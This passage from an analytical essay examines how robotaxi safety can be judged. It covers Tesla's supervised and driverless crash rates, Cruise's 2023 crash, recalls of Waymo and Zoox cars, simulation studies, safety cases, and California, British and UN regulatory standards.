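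None of these rates covers exactly the same kinds of crashes as Tesla's reports. Tesla's reports include a robotaxi that backed into an object at 1 mile per hour, which few people would report to the police. But the filmed drivers' rate for all crashes includes tyre strikes and light touches that Tesla may not have had to report, because NHTSA raised its damage threshold in 2025. A fair multiple is probably between those in the last two rows, but the available reports aren't enough to determine it.

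The mileage is uncertain too. Of the 800,000 miles, Tesla had reported about 700,000 paid miles through November, and the other 100,000 are extrapolated. Paid miles presumably exclude trips without a passenger, but crashes on those trips must still be reported. If unpaid trips added 50% to the mileage, the rate would fall from 17.5 to 11.7 crashes per million miles. The rate is also uncertain because there were only 14 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of 9.6 to 29 per million miles.

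Outsiders also couldn't tell who caused the crashes, because Tesla had withheld the written accounts as confidential business information. According to Gioino, no other company did this for all its crashes. The remaining fields showed that one robotaxi hit a fixed object at 17 miles per hour while driving straight and that another was stationary when it and a bus collided. Tesla also revised its report on a July 2025 crash from property damage only to an injury that needed hospital treatment.

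The most important missing number is how many crashes the safety drivers prevented. Electrek acknowledged in an earlier article, when Tesla's fleet had driven 250,000 miles, that nobody outside the company knew this number. The cars alone would have crashed about 35 times per million miles if safety drivers prevented one crash for each one that occurred, and about 175 times if they prevented nine for each one.

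### When a supervised crash rate is a lower bound

A supervised crash rate may set a minimum for the car's unsupervised crash rate, even if the number of prevented crashes is unknown. Electrek made this argument about Tesla, asking readers to imagine the crash rate without a human trying to prevent accidents. Under the formula for expected crashes, the unsupervised total is at least the number of real crashes, unless takeovers cause more crashes than they prevent.

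That assumption is reasonable for most test programmes, but less clearly so when the safety driver can only stop the car. Stopping prevents a crash with something ahead, but it may leave the car in the path of a driver behind. Replays of each takeover could show which effect was larger, but Tesla has not published any.

The lower bound also applies only to the same software on the same roads. A company might fix the faults that caused its earlier crashes before it removes safety drivers, or begin driverless service on easier streets. Its driverless crash rate can then be lower than its supervised rate without contradicting the bound. The bound applies to the underlying crash rate, so anyone calculating it should allow for chance. For Tesla, the lower end of the 95% interval is 9.6 crashes per million miles, compared with the estimate of 17.5.

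The bound can fail for light crashes even when it holds for all crashes together. Suppose a car would hit ten stopped vehicles at 30 miles per hour, but late takeovers prevent six of those crashes and slow the other four to 5 miles per hour. The supervised car then has four light crashes, whereas without supervision it would have had ten severe crashes and no light ones. This possibility matters when comparing Tesla's reported crashes with driverless crashes of the same kind, because most of Tesla's were at very low speeds.

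If these conditions hold, a high crash rate with a safety driver is evidence that a car is not ready to drive alone. A low rate is much weaker evidence that it is ready, because an alert safety driver can prevent crashes that a dangerous car would otherwise have.

### Tesla without safety drivers

Tesla began removing safety drivers on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports through September, over nearly 2 million miles. It counts another 19 since July 2025 with a safety driver aboard.

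The driverless cars therefore had about 12 crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 17.5 in the first months of supervised service. This difference doesn't necessarily show that the lower bound was wrong, because the software had changed, the service had spread to other cities, and the earlier mileage may leave out unpaid trips. Chance could also explain the difference. If the two rates were equal, at least 14 of the 38 crashes would fall in the supervised miles about one time in six.

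Motorhead argues that Tesla's robotaxis became less safe because crashes surged in August and September. But mileage grew faster. Tesla's driverless fleet had covered 380,000 miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. Combining those figures with Motorhead's gives a falling rate:

| Period in 2026 | Approximate driverless miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
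|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to late July | 380,000 | 9 | 24 |
| August | 620,000 | 9 | 15 |
| September | 1 million | 6 | 6 |

The dates don't line up exactly, the counts are small, and later reports could add to the September figure, so this is weak evidence that Tesla's cars improved. But it contradicts the claim that driverless crashes rose faster than miles driven.

In July, Tesla announced 380,000 driverless miles without a "notable" incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that any reported incidents involved others hitting its stationary cars. But in May, a Tesla robotaxi in Houston hit a tree stump while a remote operator was driving. His statement is hard to reconcile with that crash unless Tesla left out crashes under remote control.

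In its safety report for 22 January to 18 October, Tesla says its robotaxis drove 3.1 million driverless miles without injuring anyone, deploying an airbag, or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes that deployed an airbag, and 0.52 crashes with a pedestrian or cyclist over that distance, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*.

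The injury figure needs the most care because Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. So it excluded a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to the 2.80 that Kusano and colleagues used for all injury crashes, whoever caused them. If Tesla's estimate also includes crashes that other people started, the comparison favours its robotaxis.

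Hitting no pedestrians or cyclists is little evidence of safety, because an average human driver would have a 59% chance of hitting none over the same distance. The absence of airbag crashes is stronger evidence, because an average driver would have only a 1.7% chance of getting that far without one if Tesla's estimate of the human crash rate is right.

Federal reports also complicate the claim of zero injuries. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car driving over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour in September. One of its two passengers said they had sought medical care, and the report lists a minor injury with hospital treatment. It is unclear from the summary whether a safety driver was aboard, so this crash may not be included in Tesla's driverless figures.

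In the 43 federal reports on Tesla robotaxi crashes available in November, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour, the highest was 29, and none of the crashes happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. A record of minor crashes on slow streets provides little evidence of how the cars would do on faster roads.

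*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the eight crashes of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi reported within about two months of its public launch. Four happened in the Austin robotaxi service, at 5 miles per hour or less and without injuries. (AutoGuide reports that a safety driver was aboard in one of them, although other coverage calls all four driverless.) The other four involved test cars with a person at the wheel, including one at 53 miles per hour on a Philadelphia highway and two that caused minor injuries. The supervised cars had the more serious crashes, but three of their four were on highways, so comparing them with the driverless cars doesn't show the effect of a safety driver. Tesla also withheld the accounts of all four test crashes, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*.

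Cars without a safety driver can still get help from remote operators. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five crashes in which a remote operator had taken over a Tesla robotaxi. In July 2025, an operator took control of a car that would not move, drove it over a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. That crash is attributable to the human takeover when assessing how well the software drives alone, but it counts in full when assessing the safety of the whole service, which depends on remote driving when its cars get stuck.

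Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators take over, so outsiders don't know how many crashes those operators prevent. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the cars but do not drive them. It described one exception, a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 miles per hour, which it said it had used only in training.

Crash reports also omit dangerous driving that happens to end without contact. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, though none of the cases involved a crash or injury. These cases resemble the interventions that Google classed as significant for safety even though the replay showed no contact.

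In December 2026 Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not say whether the total includes supervised driving. If it does, dividing the number of driverless crashes by that total could make the cars look several times safer than they are.

### Cruise in 2023

In 2023, Cruise published its disputed comparison with ride-hail drivers, which found that its cars had 65% fewer collisions. Its most damaging crash came later that year, on 2 October, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was severely injured.

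On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days.

One severe crash does not prove the earlier comparison wrong, since a million miles is far too little driving to rule out a rare, dangerous fault. There is also no good independent crash rate for Cruise's whole record. IIHS judged 50 of the company's crashes between 2021 and 2024 to be police-reportable, but had no driverless mileage to divide them by.

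A count of would-have-been accidents could easily have missed this fault too. Another driver caused the first collision, so a count limited to crashes the automated car caused might have left it out. Waymo grades only the first impact in its replays, but Cruise's car made the injuries worse by moving again afterwards. A safety driver would probably have kept the car still, so to find the fault, engineers would have had to continue the replay beyond the impact and simulate what information the software had about the person underneath the car.

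## What a decision that a car is ready requires

Even if a developer showed that its car crashes less often than people do, someone would still have to decide whether that is good enough. Calling a car ready means deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable for one version of the system, in a stated operating domain and at a stated scale. A car could be ready to carry passengers around suburban Phoenix in a fleet of 100 but not on freeways, or in a fleet of 4,000. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company makes this decision. When Waymo reviews a release, it decides whether to deploy it, how many miles the fleet may drive, how to divide those miles between cities, and how quickly to move cars to the new software.

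### Three standards of acceptable risk

A regulator or company could accept a car's risk under any of these standards:

- The car is no worse than the average driver.
- The car is better than the average driver by a set margin, such as 10% or 90%.
- The car poses no unreasonable risk of any identifiable kind.

Suppose a car has half as many injury crashes as people do but drives past stopped school buses. It is better than the average driver and would pass a required margin of 50%. It still poses an unreasonable risk, because its developer knows about a fault that endangers children and could fix it or keep the car away from school routes. A low average crash rate can't make up for such a fault under the third standard, though it can under the other two.

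A margin is also useful when the human rate is uncertain. Human drivers could make 10 light contacts per million miles, as Templeton guessed, or 20, as the filmed drivers suggest. A car with 16 contacts per million miles is 20% better than the higher rate but 60% worse than the lower one. A car with four contacts is much better than either.

Engineers already use the third standard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that avoiding unreasonable risk is central to ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and to a companion standard, SOTIF, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Neither the word "unreasonable" nor the principles in these standards set a numerical limit on risk. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should make the case that a car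 is ready.

Favarò and colleagues argue that a company needs both crash rates and judgements about single events, and they call choosing between them a "false choice". They seem right, because a company can't tell from a crash rate whether the car obeys a police officer, or from a list of correctly handled situations how often the car will crash.

### The case for acting on a favourable count

When Waymo published its 47 real and simulated contacts in 2020, Templeton argued that it should deploy at once and called waiting immoral. He conceded in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety* that 6.1 million miles could not show how often the cars would kill someone. But he thought that society should ask whether the risk of the cars being too dangerous was acceptably low, instead of asking for proof that they were safe. People would keep driving during any delay, and the danger of that was already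 known. If the cars turned out to be worse than expected, a small fleet would reveal it with limited harm. (Templeton told a reader that his investments were too small to affect his opinion.)

Keeping a fleet small limits harm, but a rare fault then takes longer to show up. Suppose a car is ten times as deadly per mile as the average driver was in 2013, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 100 would cause about 0.5 deaths a year, so the first death would come after nearly two years on average. A fleet of 4,500 would cause about 25 a year, and the first would come after about two weeks. If the company stops its cars at the first death, either fleet causes one death. The small fleet does less harm if the company needs time to respond. If the cars kept running during a three-month investigation, the small fleet would cause another 0.14 deaths on average and the large one another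 six.

The best-known model of early deployment comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains that they compared early and late introduction in 500 possible futures. The futures differ in how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much more people travel, and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND describes two of them in detail:

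| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Self-driving cars reach 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 futures, and in the long term in all of them. The model assumes cars improve faster when they drive more, so cars introduced early are about 90% safer than people by 2035.

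Nearly all the benefit comes from those later, better cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of all miles would prevent about 370 deaths a year, while cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of all miles would prevent about 27,000. The model therefore supports early deployment mainly if it brings forward the date when very safe cars are common. Developers also learn from supervised driving and simulation, so the harm from waiting depends on how much faster they would learn from a large service.

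A regulator who accepted the model would still need to know that the car was 10% safer. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to find out. On the assumptions used earlier for contacts, showing a 10% improvement would take about 500 events and 56 million miles, nine times the distance in Waymo's 2020 count. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro and had worked on Google's car. RAND states that neither he nor the companies influenced the research.)

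### Objections to early deployment

A fall in total deaths can hide a transfer of risk to people who never chose to ride. Suppose that 60 people in vehicles and 40 pedestrians and cyclists die each year in a city. If self-driving cars cut the first number to 20 and raise the second to 60, total deaths fall by 20%, but deaths among people on foot or on bicycles rise by half. Templeton would presumably reply that drivers already impose risk on others. He notes that almost everyone speeds to arrive a minute earlier, which endangers others more than Waymo's cars do. But speeding is illegal, so it is a poor guide to what a regulator should permit. A better reply is to publish separate rates for people outside the car. Waymo now does so and claims large reductions for both pedestrians and cyclists. In 2020 it had only three contacts with a pedestrian or cyclist, too few to show whether its cars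 made them safer.

An average can also hide a dangerous fault. Defenders of early deployment can argue that one update can correct a fault in every car, while each new human driver has to learn from scratch. But the first correction may not work, and an update can also introduce a new fault in every car.

Finally, a bad crash could turn the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right threshold lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. Nobody has tested that belief, and Cruise's suspension in 2023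 can't settle it, because the California DMV objected both to the safety of Cruise's cars and to how the company had presented safety information.

### Dangerous driving that a contact count omits

Most of the recent robotaxi recalls concern behaviour that can occur without the car hitting anything. A recall of these cars is usually a software update that the company reports to NHTSA. The table draws on news accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) covers the recalls for obstacles and floods, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* covers those for school buses and construction zones. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* covers Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the latest two recalls.

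| Company and date | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | 1,212 | Had minor crashes with obstacles in the road |
| Waymo, December 2025 | About 3,000 | Passed school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out |
| Waymo, April 2026 | 3,791 | Could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Nearly 3,900 | Failed to recognise ramp closures and freeway construction zones |
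| Zoox, July 2026 | Over 100 | Failed to identify smoke, after one car drove into an active emergency |
| Waymo, November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

A contact count would clearly include only the behaviour in the first row. If a safety driver had stopped a car from passing a school bus, a replay would normally have shown the car driving past without touching anyone. Flooded roads are even harder to assess, because the replay would have to simulate how a car loses grip or floats.

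A fleet with a good crash record can still have a serious fault, as Waymo's freeway recalls show. Waymo began driverless freeway trips in California in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused them in May 2026, recalled the fleet in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the DMV banned driverless freeway operation on 11 November, calling it an "imminent hazard" because of the workers and equipment in those zones.

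Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. The DMV's finding is compatible with both facts, because a car that repeatedly drives into closed lanes will eventually hit a worker, and at freeway speed that crash is likely to be severe.

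Self-driving cars can also cause harm by stopping. Baron reports complaints from emergency officials in San Francisco that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked first responders. Delaying an ambulance could lead to a death that appears in no crash record. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road at once. Separate mistakes by human drivers do not normally block a city that way, so an average rate per car is a poor measure of the danger of a fault that the whole fleet shares.

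Hard braking can injure the people inside a car that hits nothing. A TechCrunch investigation based on workplace safety records, cited by Engadget, found dozens of injuries among people who tested Waymo's and Zoox's cars in 2025. The injuries included sprains and whiplash from sudden stops, often for debris that was not there. A contact count records a success when a car stops in time to avoid a contact but injures its passenger.

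### Putting the software into fatal crashes

Contact counts also contain too few severe crashes to analyse. Waymo tried to fill this gap by starting from fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) covers fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its service. An engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results.

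Of 107 fatal crashes, 72 had adequate records, a suitable vehicle and a road that Waymo had mapped, with a speed limit of 45 miles per hour or less. In simulations of these crashes, the team replaced the human drivers with Waymo's software, one at a time. The software took the role of either the initiator, whose unexpected move began the conflict, such as a driver running a red light, or the responder, who had to react, such as a driver crossing on green. The 72 crashes gave 91 roles to simulate.

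| Role given to the software | Simulations | No collision | Milder collision | Same collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided every crash as the initiator simply by not doing what the original drivers had done: running red lights, drifting out of their lanes or turning across oncoming traffic. This confirms that it follows basic rules in these places, but does not rule out occasional failures. Even if the 52 roles were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.6%.

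The responder result is more informative, because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without emergency braking or steering, which suggests that ordinary cautious driving had already removed most of the danger. In the four milder collisions, another vehicle turned left across the self-driving car's path. The estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in the best case, and from 48% to 37% in the worst. In the three unchanged collisions, someone drove into the car from behind.

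Scanlon and colleagues made several choices that counted against Waymo. They kept the other driver on a fixed course with no attempt to avoid the crash, and they ran every simulation five times and reported the worst outcome. But they did not simulate faulty hardware. They also compared the software with the drivers who had crashed, some of whom may have been drunk or inattentive. An attentive person would also have avoided many of these crashes.

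A more basic limit is that the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had. A self-driving car may have a fatal crash after making a mistake that no human driver in Chandler made in those ten years. Scanlon and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a full estimate of the cars' effect on safety.

### Scenario tests by outsiders

Waymo ran the Chandler study itself, with its own simulator. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part test that an outside body could run without seeing a company's code.

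The first part resembles a driving test. It covers 14 situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, which account for 71.5% of crashes on the kind of urban roads studied. To set the difficulty of the cut-in test, the team took 11,701 real cut-ins from a driving dataset and calculated the least braking that would avoid a collision for each combination of distance and speed. For example, if a vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead while travelling 5 metres per second slower, the car behind has to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared or more. The rarer the required braking is among human drivers, the harder the test case. The car attempts each case three times, and it fails the whole test if it has one collision in any situation.

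The second part estimates a crash rate by placing the car in simulated city traffic. Dangerous moments are rare in realistic traffic, so the simulator makes them more frequent and then corrects for this, a technique called importance sampling. If a situation *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in real traffic and *Q*(*x*) in the test, each crash in that situation counts as *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) of a crash. For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters on the road but once in ten in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of one. The team can then estimate a low crash rate from a manageable amount of simulation.

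Liu and colleagues tried this on Autoware, an open-source driving system. It failed the first part, passing six of the 14 situations according to the paper's abstract and eight according to its introduction. In the second part it crashed about three times per thousand miles. The team compares this with three crashes per million miles for people and concludes that Autoware is about 1,000 times worse. That human rate is close to the rate of police-reported crashes, so the comparison may repeat the mismatch that affected Google's early figures. Compared with filmed drivers, who had 20.2 crashes of any kind per million miles, Autoware would be about 150 times worse, which is still a clear failure. The test also revealed that the software stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem.

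Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, keep the same design but rename the first part the Behavioral Competency Test. They point out that how a car gets into danger matters as well as how it gets out. A car that lingers in another driver's blind spot is more likely to be cut off, and one that brakes hard may avoid one crash but cause another behind it. Fixed situations mostly test how a car gets out of danger, while free-running traffic also tests how it gets in.

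The estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the simulated traffic, a weakness it shares with replay simulation. Importance sampling can make a rare event common, but only if the simulator can generate that event. The 2025 trial covered junctions, roundabouts and main urban roads in normal weather, so it could not have shown that a car would drive into a flood.

### Safety cases and Waymo's release criteria

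No single test covers every hazard, so developers combine their evidence in a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines this as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver, together with the supporting evidence. Developers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something people can check. One such claim might be that the system will have crashes severe enough to set off an airbag less often than human drivers do. A count of would-have-been accidents could support this claim if the replays model other drivers correctly. A reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt that they do, such as evidence that real drivers react more slowly than the modelled ones.

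Waymo's safety case rests on the 12 criteria that Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues published in 2025. The fifth, "Predicted Collision Risk", uses would-have-been accidents directly. Waymo combines real collisions, simulated collisions, and near misses from testing and earlier service to estimate how many collisions per million miles a release will have at each level of severity. It then compares the estimate with an adjusted human benchmark. Reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the new release is better than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounters.

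This is a more careful use of the count than the original comparison with human drivers, and it is one criterion among 12. Other criteria cover much of what the count omits:

| Gap in a contact count | Waymo's criterion |
|---|---|
| Rare, severe crashes | High-severity assessment, which examines situations with a high potential for injury |
| Ability to avoid crashes that others start | Collision avoidance tests against a model such as NIEON |
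| Blocking traffic or getting stranded | Impeded progress |
| Passing school buses or entering closed roads | Compliance with the rules of the road |
| Danger to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | A separate review of encounters with them |
| Hazards that appear only in service | Field monitoring, with the power to suspend the service |

The remaining criteria deal with system hazards, cybersecurity, engineering requirements, software bugs and the tracking of known risks.

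Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, so an outsider can't tell what predicted collision rate would stop a release. No criterion outranks the others, and the final judgement is partly qualitative because, in their view, nobody can yet combine every kind of risk into one number. They report that a single event has blocked a deployment. The specialists who run each method report to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's safety board. Separate teams write and review the safety case, but they are also inside the company.

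The freeway service is a discouraging test of this process. If Waymo applied its criteria as described, its reviewers judged the cars ready for freeways in November 2025 and again in July 2026, and the cars entered construction zones after both decisions. Field monitoring worked better, at least in May, when Waymo paused the service without waiting for an order. An outside reviewer might have made the same mistakes, but would have had less incentive to resume the service by July.

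### What regulators ask for

American federal law has traditionally not required anyone to approve how a car drives before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall later if it finds an unreasonable risk to safety. A low crash rate is no defence against such a finding, so a company with Waymo's record still has to recall its fleet.

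California does require approval in advance. Under its April 2026 rules, a company has to test with safety drivers, then without them, before it can apply to deploy. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports a minimum of 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The lower figure is too small to establish a crash rate, so the requirement makes more sense as a minimum of experience than as proof of safety. A car that drove 50,000 miles without a contact could still have a rate of up to 60 contacts per million miles, three times that of the filmed drivers.

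The new rules also cover harms that involve no contact. According to the California DMV, local officials can order robotaxis to leave or stay out of an emergency area, and companies that disobey may lose their permits. The DMV also added standards for remote staff and stricter readiness criteria.

California's permits apply to a stated operating domain. The DMV approved a larger one for Waymo in November 2025. Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission, which regulates passenger services, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. A year later, the DMV banned Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on surface streets. To regain freeway access, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and more miles without a crash would not be enough.

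Britain and the United Nations vehicle forum have adopted standards based on a good driver instead of an average one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which approved vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The UN forum's Regulation No. 157 requires that a lane-keeping system pose no unreasonable risk to the car's occupants or anyone else and cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. A car that only matched the average crash rate could fail to meet either standard.
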